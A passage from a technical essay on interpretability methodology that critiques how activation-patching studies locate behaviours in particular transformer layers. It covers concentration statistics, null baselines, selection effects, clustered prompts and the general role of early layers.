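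Researchers also need a rule for breaking ties when they identify the peak layer. In the imaginary landmark model, patching the stream at the landmark's position gave a recovery of exactly 1 at layers 1 to 7. NumPy's argmax function, which is commonly used to find a maximum, returns the first of several equal values. Layer 1 would therefore be the peak layer on every prompt, with a modal share of 1, although it does nothing in that model. In a real experiment, rounding errors would probably break the ties, but the peak layer would still always be one of layers 1 to 7.

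### How the vote can mislead

Counting peaks ignores how far the top layer's score exceeds the others. Suppose that on each of the seven prompts where layer 2 scores highest, it scores 0.31, six other layers score 0.29, and the remaining five score 0. The modal share is still 0.7, but seven layers have almost the same effect, and layer 2 accounts for only 15% of the total score (0.31 of 2.05).

We can see this in the statistics by calculating entropy from the scores instead of the votes. We divide each layer's score on a prompt by the sum of the scores over all layers, and use the resulting shares in place of $v_l$. On these seven prompts, the entropy is 2.81 bits, the normalised entropy is 0.78, and the effective number of layers is 7.0, compared with 2.6 from the votes.

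Testing more prompts would not reveal the problem. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, equal to layer 2's lead. Layer 2 would then come first on about 41% of such prompts, and each of its six rivals on about 10%. Across a thousand prompts, layer 2 would almost certainly be the modal layer. The modal layer can therefore be very stable even when it matters only slightly more than six others.

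A simpler statistic is the share of the total score that belongs to the top k layers:

$$T_k = \frac{\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest layer scores}}{\text{sum of all layer scores}}$$

In the example, $T_1$ is 15% and $T_3$ is 43%. If all twelve layers were used equally, the values would be 8% and 25%. If only one layer were used, both would be 100%.

These shares describe the shape of a profile but, like recoveries, don't measure how much of the computation each layer does. Negative scores are also a problem because they can make the sum very small. Setting them to zero hides layers that reduce the behaviour, while taking absolute values gives a layer that scores −0.3 the same weight as one that scores 0.3. Either choice is defensible, but papers should report which they made because it can change the result.

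Averaging over prompts before measuring concentration can also give a different result from averaging afterward. The patterns below, all for a 12-layer model, show how much the measures can differ.

| Pattern | Modal share | Effective layers, from votes | Effective layers within each prompt | Effective layers after averaging scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only layer 2 has an effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
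| Layer 2 scores 0.31 and six others 0.29 on every prompt | 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Only layer 2 has an effect on half the prompts, and only layer 9 on the rest | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One layer has an effect on each prompt, and all 12 take equal turns | 0.08 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

The top two rows look the same in the votes, and averaging the scores makes the bottom row look like a model in which all 12 layers contribute equally to every prompt. A study therefore supports step 1 only if it finds few effective layers both within each prompt and across the votes.

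### Entropy in practice

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied normalised entropy to averaged scores. They fine-tuned four models, ranging in size from GPT-2 small (12 layers) to Llama-2-7B (32 layers), on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. They then scored every edge between components using edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching.

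The approximation avoids running the model once per edge. For each prompt, the program records how much the activation differs between the clean and corrupted runs. It multiplies this difference by the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the activation changes. If a is the activation and $\mathcal{L}$ the output measure, the score is

$$S = \left|\,\text{average over prompts of } \nabla_a \mathcal{L} \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\,\right|$$

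Li and colleagues kept the 400 edges with the highest scores, added up the scores in each layer and calculated the normalised entropy of the totals. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, and Li and colleagues describe the important components as highly localised.

That description fits the lower end of the range better than the upper end. In a 12-layer model, 0.40 corresponds to 2.7 effective layers and 0.74 to 6.3. In a 32-layer model, they correspond to 4 and 13. A profile whose effective layers make up a third or half of the network is uneven but hardly confined to a few layers.

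Counting only the top 400 edges also tends to lower the entropy. A layer with many weak edges scores zero if they all fall just outside the top 400, even if their combined effect is substantial. Li and colleagues support their claim of localisation by showing that entropy was much lower for important edges than for changes in attention patterns during fine-tuning. But they averaged the attention changes over every head in each layer, without a cutoff, so the cutoff may account for part of the gap. Repeating the calculation with the top 200, the top 800 and all edges would show how much of the gap it explains.

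The formula averages an edge's effects across prompts before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half scores zero. The resulting profile therefore provides little evidence about the claim in step 1 that the important layers stay the same from prompt to prompt.

The paper also reports that the layers whose attention patterns changed most in fine-tuning were often not the layers with the most important edges. Using the change in attention patterns to measure importance would therefore have picked out different layers.

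### How the attribution method changes the depth profile

Even methods designed to measure the same thing can give different results about depth. Li and Subramani scored components in five models on six tasks with two methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points, five in their study, on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. Averaging helps when the gradient is close to zero at one end of the line, where the simple approximation would miss an important component. Relevance patching (RelP) uses a single backward pass but replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal calculated by modified rules.

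With both methods, the circuits lay mostly in the later layers, but EAP-IG had more of its components in earlier layers than RelP did. The models and prompts were the same, so a researcher could strengthen or weaken a case for early layers just by switching methods.

The two methods disagree about more than depth. On the same prompt, their component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The task circuits built from those scores had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). EAP-IG's own circuits for two different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56.

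The depth profile depends partly on the kind of component a method prefers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, one per layer, so the top 10% contains 24 components. On addition, EAP-IG's top 24 included an average of 23.7 MLP blocks. A set with that many blocks must span almost every layer, whatever the model is doing. With a cutoff of 1%, the set shrinks to three MLP blocks and can't occupy more than three layers. The same scores would support a claim that layer use is widely distributed at the 10% cutoff and tightly concentrated at 1%.

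Changing the corrupted prompt also changes the scores. Li and colleagues corrupted the sentiment task's prompts by replacing the words that carried the sentiment with a mask token. When they used "neutral", "blank" or "abc" instead, the rank correlation with the original edge scores in GPT-2 small was 0.71 or 0.72. They reasonably call this a strong correlation, but the peak could still move to another layer if the two layers had similar scores, because a correlation over all edges doesn't guarantee the order of the highest-scoring few.

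Attribution scores don't directly measure the effect of a patch, so it is useful to run actual patches at the layers the method ranks highest and at some it ranks low. If two methods show a peak in the same place and the patches agree, the location is much more credible than it would be from a single profile.

### Comparing layers with patches of equal size

Patching can also change some layers more than others. The clean and corrupted runs often drift further apart in later layers, so copying a clean state may alter a late layer much more than an early one. A late peak could then reflect the size of the patch more than the role of the layer.

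Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, controlled for this in Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. They studied multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly as first worded but incorrectly after rewording. For each question, they intervened at one of six layers, moving the residual stream at the reworded prompt's final token towards its value in the original run.

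Let $c_l$ be the vector from the reworded state to the original state at layer $l$, and $D_l$ its length. For each question, they took the smallest of the six lengths, $D_{\min}$, and applied the patch

$$v_l = 0.5\, D_{\min}\, \frac{c_l}{D_l}$$

Each layer therefore received a change of the same length in its own corrective direction. The score was the gain in the margin, which is the right option's logit minus the highest wrong option's logit. The average scores over 72 questions were as follows.

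| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in margin | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

Patches worked better at layer 54 than at layer 56, by 0.049 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.096). The difference is small, but it is evidence against depth alone producing the profile, because layer 56 would have come first if patches simply worked better closer to the output. The rise from layer 52 to layer 54 was much clearer, at 0.196 (interval 0.143 to 0.258).

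Matching the length of the patches greatly reduced the effect at layer 54. When Hu and colleagues moved the state at that layer halfway to its original value, without limiting the length of the patch, the margin on the same 72 questions rose by 2.153. With the matched patch, it rose by 0.465. The two runs were closest at layer 40 for every question, so the matched patch made half of the full correction at layer 40 and a much smaller fraction of it at layer 54. Even so, the patch at layer 40 had almost no effect.

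One likely reason is that the final token had not yet received the relevant information, as in the landmark example. Later layers would still copy it from the reworded question and largely undo the correction. Equal patch sizes don't remove this effect. All six layers are also in the last 40% of the network, so the experiment doesn't compare them with early layers.

Copying the full clean state is useful for finding where the behaviour's information normally passes, while matching the sizes of the patches is useful for comparing how sensitive the output is to each layer. Suppose the full patch changes the state at layer A by a length of 10 and raises the margin by 1.0, and at layer B changes it by a length of 2 and raises the margin by 0.4. Layer A carries more of the natural difference between the runs, but layer B has twice the effect per unit of change (0.2 against 0.1). The peak layer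 is therefore A without matching and could well be B with it.

Equal length is only one way to match changes across layers. The residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so a change of fixed length is a smaller fraction of the state in later layers. Matching changes as a fraction of the state's length would favour later layers more. If a peak appears with both kinds of matching, we can be more confident that it doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

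### Concentrated compared with what?

Equal chances for every layer are a poor baseline for judging a modal share of 0.7. Under that baseline, each layer's expected share would be 1 in 12, and the chance that any layer would win seven or more of ten prompts would be about 3 in 100,000. But the layers of a trained transformer should not be expected to win equally often, because some, including early layers, may score highly on nearly every task.

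A more relevant null distribution is the distribution of peak layers for unrelated behaviours in the same model. Suppose layer 2 is the peak layer on 60% of prompts across other tasks. It would then have a 38% chance of being the peak layer on at least seven of ten prompts, so the result in the worked example would be little evidence that the model uses layer 2 differently for this behaviour than for others.

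Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, report figures that show how much the choice of null can matter. For each task, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token on two contrasting sets of prompts, then found the 200 neurons whose average activation differed most between the sets. Two of their tasks, recalling capitals and making a verb agree with its subject, have little obvious connection. The percentage of the 200 neurons that fell in the last three layers was as follows:

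| Model | Capitals | Subject–verb agreement | If spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 89.0% | 80.5% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 86.5% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 61.5% | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 68.5% | 57.5% | 8.3% |

In the instruction-tuned Llama model, three of the 16 layers contain 86.5% of the neurons for capitals, more than four times the even share. On its own, this is weak evidence of a special mechanism for capitals near the end of the network, because subject–verb agreement is almost as concentrated. Its figure is four points lower, a difference of eight neurons out of 200. In the base version of Qwen, agreement is more concentrated than capitals.

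The method may produce some of this pattern. Herring and colleagues ranked neurons from all layers together by the raw difference in activation. If activations tend to be larger in later layers, the top 200 will come mostly from those layers even when the relative differences are the same in every layer. Using the last token may add to this bias, because that is where the model prepares its output. A null distribution built from other tasks includes these biases if it uses the same method and token position, but an even distribution across layers does not.

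These figures count neurons, not peak layers, and they show where activations differ, not whether the neurons have any causal effect. The discovery sets were small, with eight prompts on each side. Two tasks are too few to serve as a general null for either model, but they do show that strong concentration can be ordinary.

The entropy statistic has an even null built into it. The difference between the maximum entropy and the measured entropy, $\log_2 L - H$, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the votes from an even distribution. To use a better null, we can replace the even distribution with the vote shares $q_l$ from unrelated behaviours:

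$$D = \sum_{l} v_l \log_2 \frac{v_l}{q_l}$$

For the ten votes in the worked example, the divergence from an even distribution is 3.58 − 1.36, or 2.23 bits using unrounded values. If, on unrelated behaviours, layer 2 wins 60% of prompts, layers 1 and 3 win 15% each, and the other nine layers share the remaining 10% evenly, the divergence from that distribution is only 0.36 bits. Most of this comes from the single prompt that peaked at layer 9, outside the concentration, because layer 9 rarely wins on other tasks.

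With only ten votes, a divergence of 0.36 bits could easily arise by chance. To check, the researcher could draw many sets of ten prompts from the unrelated behaviours, calculate D for each set, and count how often D is at least 0.36 bits.

The choice of comparison tasks affects how demanding the test is. The tasks should match the behaviour under study in prompt length and format, kind of corruption and type of answer, or the profiles may differ for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. But tasks too closely related to the behaviour may use the same circuit, which then won't stand out against the null. Several comparison tasks, some more closely related to the behaviour than others, would be better than one.

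A behaviour that matches the null may still depend on a circuit. Layer counts don't show whether the model uses one set of components for many tasks or different components that happen to be in the same layer.

### Picking the best of many layers

Researchers usually choose which layer to report after seeing the scores for all of them. If none of 32 layers has an effect and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 81%. Scores at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance, but it usually stays well above 5%.

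In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) ran a search of this kind on Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, to test whether the model uses a respondent's demographic identity when it predicts answers to survey questions. In each patch, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads in one layer, at a token that named the person's identity, with activations from a prompt about another group. Robbani then measured how far the model's prediction shifted towards that group's real survey answers, and repeated this at every layer for six pairs of attributes, such as race and religion.

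Robbani used a max-statistic test to correct for choosing the best layer. If patching has no effect, each shift is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs of the shifts at random, recalculates the t statistic (the average shift divided by its standard error) at every layer, and records the largest. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the best layer's score when patching has no effect at any layer. The observed best score must exceed nearly all of that distribution to count as significant. Because each random flip applies to all layers at once, the test also accounts for the correlation between them.

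For race and political ideology, layer 11 had the highest score (t = 3.22). Robbani had already identified layer 11 in a separate analysis of how the model represents demographic groups. The p-value is 0.0020 if layer 11 is treated as chosen in advance, but 0.066 if it is treated as the highest-scoring layer in a search through 32. Multiplying the first p-value by 32 gives about the same correction for searching. Naming the layer before looking at the patching results can therefore make a doubtful finding fairly strong.

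Selection also inflates the size of an effect, a problem known as the winner's curse. In another part of the study, Robbani searched 1,024 attention heads for those whose outputs arranged demographic groups in the same way as the groups' real opinions did. The score was a rank correlation, with 1 meaning a perfect match. When Robbani shuffled the groups' labels to remove any true match, the cutoff for the top 5% of winning scores was still between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the attributes.

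The best attention head for race and religion had a correlation of 0.45. Robbani then chose the head on part of the data and scored it on the rest, either by holding out one of four prompt templates or by splitting the demographic groups in half. The correlation fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. For age and political party, it fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63, so most of that effect was real.

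The same method works for a modal layer. A researcher can identify the modal layer on half of the prompts and calculate its share of the votes on the other half. If layer 2 receives 70% of the votes in the half used to select it and 40% in the other, 40% is the better estimate for new prompts. The same layer should also be modal in most random splits of the data.

### Prompts that are not independent

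Interpretability datasets often contain many versions of a few sentences. The 100,000 indirect-object prompts, for example, came from 15 templates. If the template largely determines which layer scores highest, the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 100,000.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. With $n$ prompts in groups of size $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between the scores of prompts in the same group, the effective number of independent prompts is

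$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For each pair of attributes, Robbani's experiment had 240 items, with 20 questions for each of 12 pairings of two demographic groups. Even if the correlation between items within a pairing were only 0.2, the 240 items would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones, and with a correlation of 1, they would provide as much as 12.

Robbani analysed the results twice, first treating all 240 items as independent, then averaging the 20 questions in each pairing and using the 12 averages. Robbani corrected for choosing among 32 layers in both analyses.

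| Attributes | Best layer, 240 items | p | Best layer, 12 pairings | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 11 | 0.0005 | 11 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 1 | 0.0005 | 8 | 0.122 |
| Age and party | 15 | 0.015 | 14 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 8 | 0.036 | 8 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 9 | 0.143 | 15 | 0.822 |
| Race and party | 14 | 0.177 | 4 | 0.524 |

Four of the six results pass the usual 5% threshold when the unit of analysis is the item (240 items), but none passes when it is the pairing (12 pairings). The best layer also changes in four cases. The race and religion case is the most relevant to the argument from early layers. Its best layer in the item analysis was layer 1, with a very small p-value, and a paper could easily have reported this as an early-layer effect. In the pairing analysis, the best layer was layer 8 and the evidence for it was weak.

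Averaging in this way is conservative, as Robbani acknowledges, and 12 pairings give little power to detect a small effect. In the second analysis, the 240 items from these pairings were not enough to establish a peak at layer 1, but this doesn't show that the layer is unimportant.

The worked example could have the same weakness. If the ten prompts came from three templates and all seven votes for layer 2 came from one of them, the modal share would still be 0.7, but it would show only that one sentence pattern peaks at layer 2 and two others do not. One safeguard is to count one vote per template, or to leave out each template in turn and see whether the modal layer changes. Adding ten new templates would also help, but adding a thousand names to the same three would not.

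## What early layers do for every task

Comparing a behaviour with unrelated ones is especially important when it depends most on an early layer, because a language model needs its early layers for almost any text. When researchers damage one layer at a time and measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text, the first layer usually matters far more than most others. We therefore learn little about a particular behaviour by finding that it also depends on the first layer.

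### Deleting and swapping layers

The simplest way to damage a layer is to delete it, so that the residual stream passes through unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, almost imperceptibly. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in ResNets, image-recognition networks whose layers also add their outputs to a running total. Image networks without this additive structure were not robust to deletion, so the robustness probably comes from the architecture rather than from anything about language.

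In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 6 before layer 5. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that the order of some operations matters little.

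These are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show that a middle layer is unnecessary for a particular task. A layer could be essential for indirect-object sentences but still hardly affect the average, because such sentences are rare. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, cite a case where removing half of a model's layers barely changed its score on a test of general knowledge but did affect its performance on mathematics. Other components may also compensate for a deleted layer and hide its normal role.

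Deletion results also don't carry over directly to patching. Patching doesn't measure work that a layer does equally in both runs, so it doesn't capture the first layer's general usefulness. The layer can still score highly on every task, but only at the words that differ between the prompts or at positions that attend to them.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages. They looked for signs of these stages in 16 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

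| Stage | Proposed work | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens; damage to the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Works out meaning in context | Classifiers that separate a river bank from a robbed bank do best on states from the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the depth |
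| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them in the last few layers |

Most of this evidence is correlational, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average path. As a rough guide, though, the stages suggest that when a behaviour depends on recognising a word or a name, early layers will do some of the work, and that the same layers will do similar work for unrelated tasks.

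Experiments by Csordás and colleagues suggest that this expectation should cover more than the first few layers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten mathematics word problems. They skipped one layer and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Layers in the first half strongly influenced later layers. Layers in the second half barely influenced one another, although skipping them affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping layers in the first half.

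In another version, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. They recorded the largest change across tokens and prompts, so the near absence of an effect is more convincing than a low average would be, although ten problems is a small sample.

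This matters for patching because the clean and corrupted prompts often differ in a word well before the answer. If the second half of the network passes little to later tokens, the first half must move the information about that word to later positions. Patches at that word would then work only in the first half on nearly any task, so this pattern would be weak evidence about how the model performs a particular task.

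### A steep profile without a task

Layers can differ greatly in how much they matter for ordinary text prediction. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, measured this in SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 layers, numbered 0 to 29. For each layer, Wietrzykowski replaced the weights with the average of the two neighbouring layers' weights and recorded the perplexity on ten English sentences. The original model had a perplexity of 22.60.

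| Layer | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | +2,737% |
| 2 | +186% |
| 3 to 7 | +8% to +23% |
| 8 | +2,396% |
| 9 | +378% |
| 10 | +9,871% |
| 11 | +63,419% |
| 12 to 22 | −0.6% to +28% |
| 23 to 28 | +19% to +212% |
| 29 | 0.0% |

This profile came from test sentences that were a mix of facts, definitions and descriptions. A researcher who found the same profile while studying a single behaviour might well infer a circuit in layers 8 to 11 with an input stage in layer 1.

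The percentages exaggerate the differences between layers because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Damaging layer 11 raises the loss by about 6.5, and damaging layer 1 raises it by about 3.3. Measured by loss, layer 11 is therefore about twice as important as layer 1, whereas the percentages differ by a factor of 23.

The zeros at layers 0 and 29 are probably an artefact of the averaging procedure, which may have left those layers unchanged because each has only one neighbour. When Wietrzykowski added random noise to their weights instead, perplexity rose to 38.6 for layer 0 and 1,289 for layer 29, so the paper's label of "redundant" for both is hard to accept.

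Replacing weights with an average is also harsher than deletion in one respect, because it makes the layer add something it was never trained to add. That could explain why the middle of this model looks so fragile, whereas Lad and colleagues found middle layers robust, although the models also differ. The profile comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence of where peaks fall in others. But it shows that one layer can dominate without any particular task to explain it.

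### Detokenisation and local context

Tokens don't always match units of meaning. The tokenizer may split a long word into several fragments, and a name like "Michael Jordan" has a meaning that neither part has alone. Models seem to handle this in their early layers by combining information from the parts at the last token of the word or name.

Lad and colleagues looked for heads that do this by comparing 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word with sequences that did not. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, they found a head in which the last token of words such as "refurbishments" attended most strongly to the word's first token. The head did not show this pattern on the other sequences. Heads in early layers generally put most of their attention on nearby tokens, and attention reached further back in deeper layers.

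To test whether early layers specialise in local processing, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind removed all distant context. The test had four steps.

1. Run the model on an arbitrary text and store the residual stream at some token after every layer.
2. Cut the text down to the last five tokens, ending at the same token, and run the model again.
3. Subtract the average stream over all tokens from both versions, because a large shared component would make any two states look alike.
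4. Compare the two versions at each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

If early layers used only the last few tokens, the similarity would be close to 1 in those layers and fall later. It was much higher in early layers and declined gradually until about layer 10. But it did not reach 1 even with a ten-token context, so early layers also receive some information from further back. The team calls this a "soft specialisation".

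High similarity could also arise without specialisation if the current token dominates the stream and each layer changes it only slightly. To check this, the team cut the text down to the current token alone. Similarity to the full-context state was then much lower than with five tokens, even immediately after the first layer, so nearby tokens affect the state from the start. This is hard to reconcile with Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as a function of the current token only, although in both accounts the layer mostly prepares the input.

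The specialisation also varied by token type. After the first layer, with ten tokens of context, similarity was extremely high for most alphabetic tokens, including word fragments. It was lower for common words such as "the" and "it", and substantially lower for punctuation. One of the team's guesses is that the model must first use neighbouring tokens to interpret a fragment, but can start longer-range processing at once on a token whose meaning is already clear. The model may also use a comma to summarise a clause longer than ten tokens.

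Given these results, an early effect at the changed word or a few tokens after it is unsurprising, because local processing would produce one for almost any prompt. An early effect twenty tokens later would need more explanation, unless the token there is a full stop or a comma.

### Three readings of an early peak

When an early layer has the largest effect on prompt after prompt, the result can have more than one explanation, even if the patch and the scoring are correct.

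- **Computation:** the early layers work out the result that the behaviour needs. In the landmark example, they look up the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.
- **Intake:** the early layers turn the words into a usable form, as they would for any task, and later layers do the work specific to the behaviour. They might join the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" and leave the lookup to others.
- **Selection:** the early layers set a signal that determines which later components do the work. They might mark the question as one about location, so that a later head retrieves the city and not the date of construction.

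Early layers can matter most for a behaviour without computing it, because the early peak may come from intake or selection rather than computation. If it comes from intake, the peak would be real and stable, but it would appear in every task that uses the same words. If it comes from selection, there could be a reusable circuit, but most of it would lie in later layers that the peak does not identify.

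### Computation or intake

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, report an early peak that looks like computation. They told Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, to answer multiple-choice questions as a particular kind of student, such as an Asian student or a good student. The clean and corrupted prompts differed only in the token for the kind of student. They used questions that the model answered correctly in one role and incorrectly in the other. For each patch, they measured how much the correct option's logit rose relative to the four options' average logit.

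Across all ten pairs of identities, patching had the largest effect in the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 3 and the attention blocks of layers 9 to 11. Patching the first MLP block at the identity token alone worked nearly as well as patching it at every position. Patching later MLP blocks at only that token had little or no effect.

Poonia and Jain then separated each MLP block's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers. They added the change in the block's output to the residual stream just before the model's final normalisation step, where no later layer could process it. Only MLP blocks near the end of the network had a direct effect, so the early blocks do not push the model towards an answer by themselves. They could still compute an intermediate result that later layers use.

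They interpret the early blocks as processing the meaning of the identity, because the grammar of the prompt stays the same when the word changes. As support, they note that swapping "good" for "sharp" had a smaller effect than most other swaps. However, words with similar meanings often have similar embeddings before any layer acts. Intake of the changed token would therefore produce the same result, and it would also explain why the effect appears in the first MLP block at the one token that differs.

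Poonia and Jain found middle-layer heads that attended strongly to racial identities. When they patched in MLP activations from a run with a word like "good" or "bad", attention to the identity token fell significantly. For most of these heads, only patches in the first layer had much impact, so the heads depend on the first layer's output. This is compatible with both intake and selection. The persona had little effect on answers overall. Negative descriptions lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.0027 compared with positive ones.

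An attribute may even be easy to read from an early layer long before it affects the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of a conversation partner. The model played both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. Okamoto and Sarti trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the partner's level from the residual stream at the last token before the model's next turn, at every fourth of its 80 layers.

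The probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8, fell to near the chance level of 25% by layer 40, and didn't recover. To find where the information mattered, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations in which the partner's level differed, added the difference between the two states to the stream at one layer, and measured how far this shifted the prediction of a probe at the last layer. On a scale where 1 is a complete shift, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. A random vector of the same length produced no comparable rise.

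Part of the rise comes from the experiment's design. As in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the patch changes only the final token, so later layers can undo an early patch by attending to the partner's words again. A patch at the last layer should score 1 regardless of what the vector represents, and it scored 1.01. Layer 36 may therefore be where the model finishes gathering information about the partner rather than where it starts using it.

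The last-layer probe is also a weak measure of the partner's expertise. Probes at that depth could hardly identify it in held-out cases, so this one may have been responding to other features of the conversations. The two conversations in a pair differed in much more than expertise, and the random vector can't control for those other differences.

The model's output gives more solid evidence. Patching the final token's state in the first few layers left 97% of the five most probable next tokens unchanged, compared with about 67% at layer 32. That early state therefore had little influence on what the model would write next, even though the partner's level was easiest to read there. This counts against computation in the early layers at the final token, but it doesn't test those layers at the partner's own words, where intake would happen.

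The best evidence for computation comes from models that process both images and text. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 such models, many of which consist of an image encoder attached to an existing language model, with their text-only counterparts. For example, a model saw a picture of a glacier and had to say which country it is in, while the text-only model received the glacier's name. Even though the comparison excluded pictures that the model could not identify, 11 of the 14 recalled fewer facts from pictures than their counterparts did from names. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for its text-only version.

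Attribution patching suggested why the LLaVA models lost accuracy with pictures. In all the text-only models tested, recall depended on early layers at the tokens of the name and on middle-to-late layers at the last token. Only the middle-to-late site was active in the three LLaVA models, while both sites were active in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy with pictures. Probe results on images of 50 kinds of object were consistent with this. The probes could identify the object in the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, but in the LLaVA models they did poorly until the middle-to-late layers, where they improved sharply.

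This result suggests that the early layers, in addition to handling intake, supply facts that later layers can't fully replace. If the early layers only recognised the name, a LLaVA model that recognised the object in later layers should recall facts about it just as well, but it doesn't.

Venhoff and colleagues tested this explanation by copying early MLP outputs from the text-only model, at the tokens of the name, into the corresponding LLaVA model. They used questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. They chose the position to patch with a gradient-based search. Patching there recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, while patching at random positions recovered 16%. Copying the LLaVA model's own later states back into earlier layers recovered 13%.

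The extra 19 points over random positions are evidence that the early outputs help, but the copied outputs may contain the name in a familiar form as well as facts about the object. If the only problem was that recognition came too late, copying later states back should have helped, although those states may have been in a form that earlier layers couldn't use. The attribution method also corrupted its inputs with random noise, which Zhang and Nanda suspect disturbs early layers most. The evidence still favours computation, but the early layers seem to compute general knowledge about an object that is useful for many different questions.

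### A signal that selects later processing

An instruction is a plausible selection signal because it can change what the model should do with the same input. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models an adjective and asked for either its comparative or its opposite. They stored the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, which was always a punctuation mark. They then ran the model on the adjective with a filler token in place of the instruction, copied the stored state into the filler's position, and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking.

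The instruction comes before the adjective, so the copied state can't contain the answer. A full stop could plausibly hold an early summary of a whole instruction, given the Google DeepMind team's findings on punctuation.

Patching two layers together often improved performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. When asked whether an animal can fly, the 1B models did best with pairs such as layers 3 and 7, or 3 and 4. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that the layers interact non-linearly, and argue that testing components one at a time can miss such interactions. They ran their statistical test on the ten best pairs for each task, so selection probably inflated the effect.

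Some of this also has a simpler explanation. A patch at layer 7 alone comes too late for tokens that would normally read the instruction in earlier layers. If only layer 3 is patched, the filler's position cannot read the rest of the instruction in later layers. Patching both keeps the position closer to its normal state across more layers.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether the instruction selects a route by tracing paths from its last token to the output. They replaced the model's non-linear steps with linear ones that match them at the current input, and followed each head only to the token it attended to most. They kept the paths that put the right answer among the top 100 tokens and counted how often each head appeared in them. For three instructions (comparative, antonym and animal colour), the pattern of head use was nearly identical in layers 0 to 3 and differed between tasks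 in later layers. They conclude that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors".

The pattern fits selection, but it would also arise for other reasons. Early heads mostly handle local context, so we would expect them to be similar for similar instructions. Later heads would differ because the method keeps only paths that promote the right answer, which is "bigger" in one case and "small" in the other. The tracing was limited to 1B models. It also involved no intervention, so it doesn't show that the instruction's state caused the later heads to change. Testing that would require copying the antonym instruction's state into a comparative run and checking whether the heads important for antonyms become important there.

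### Controls that separate the readings

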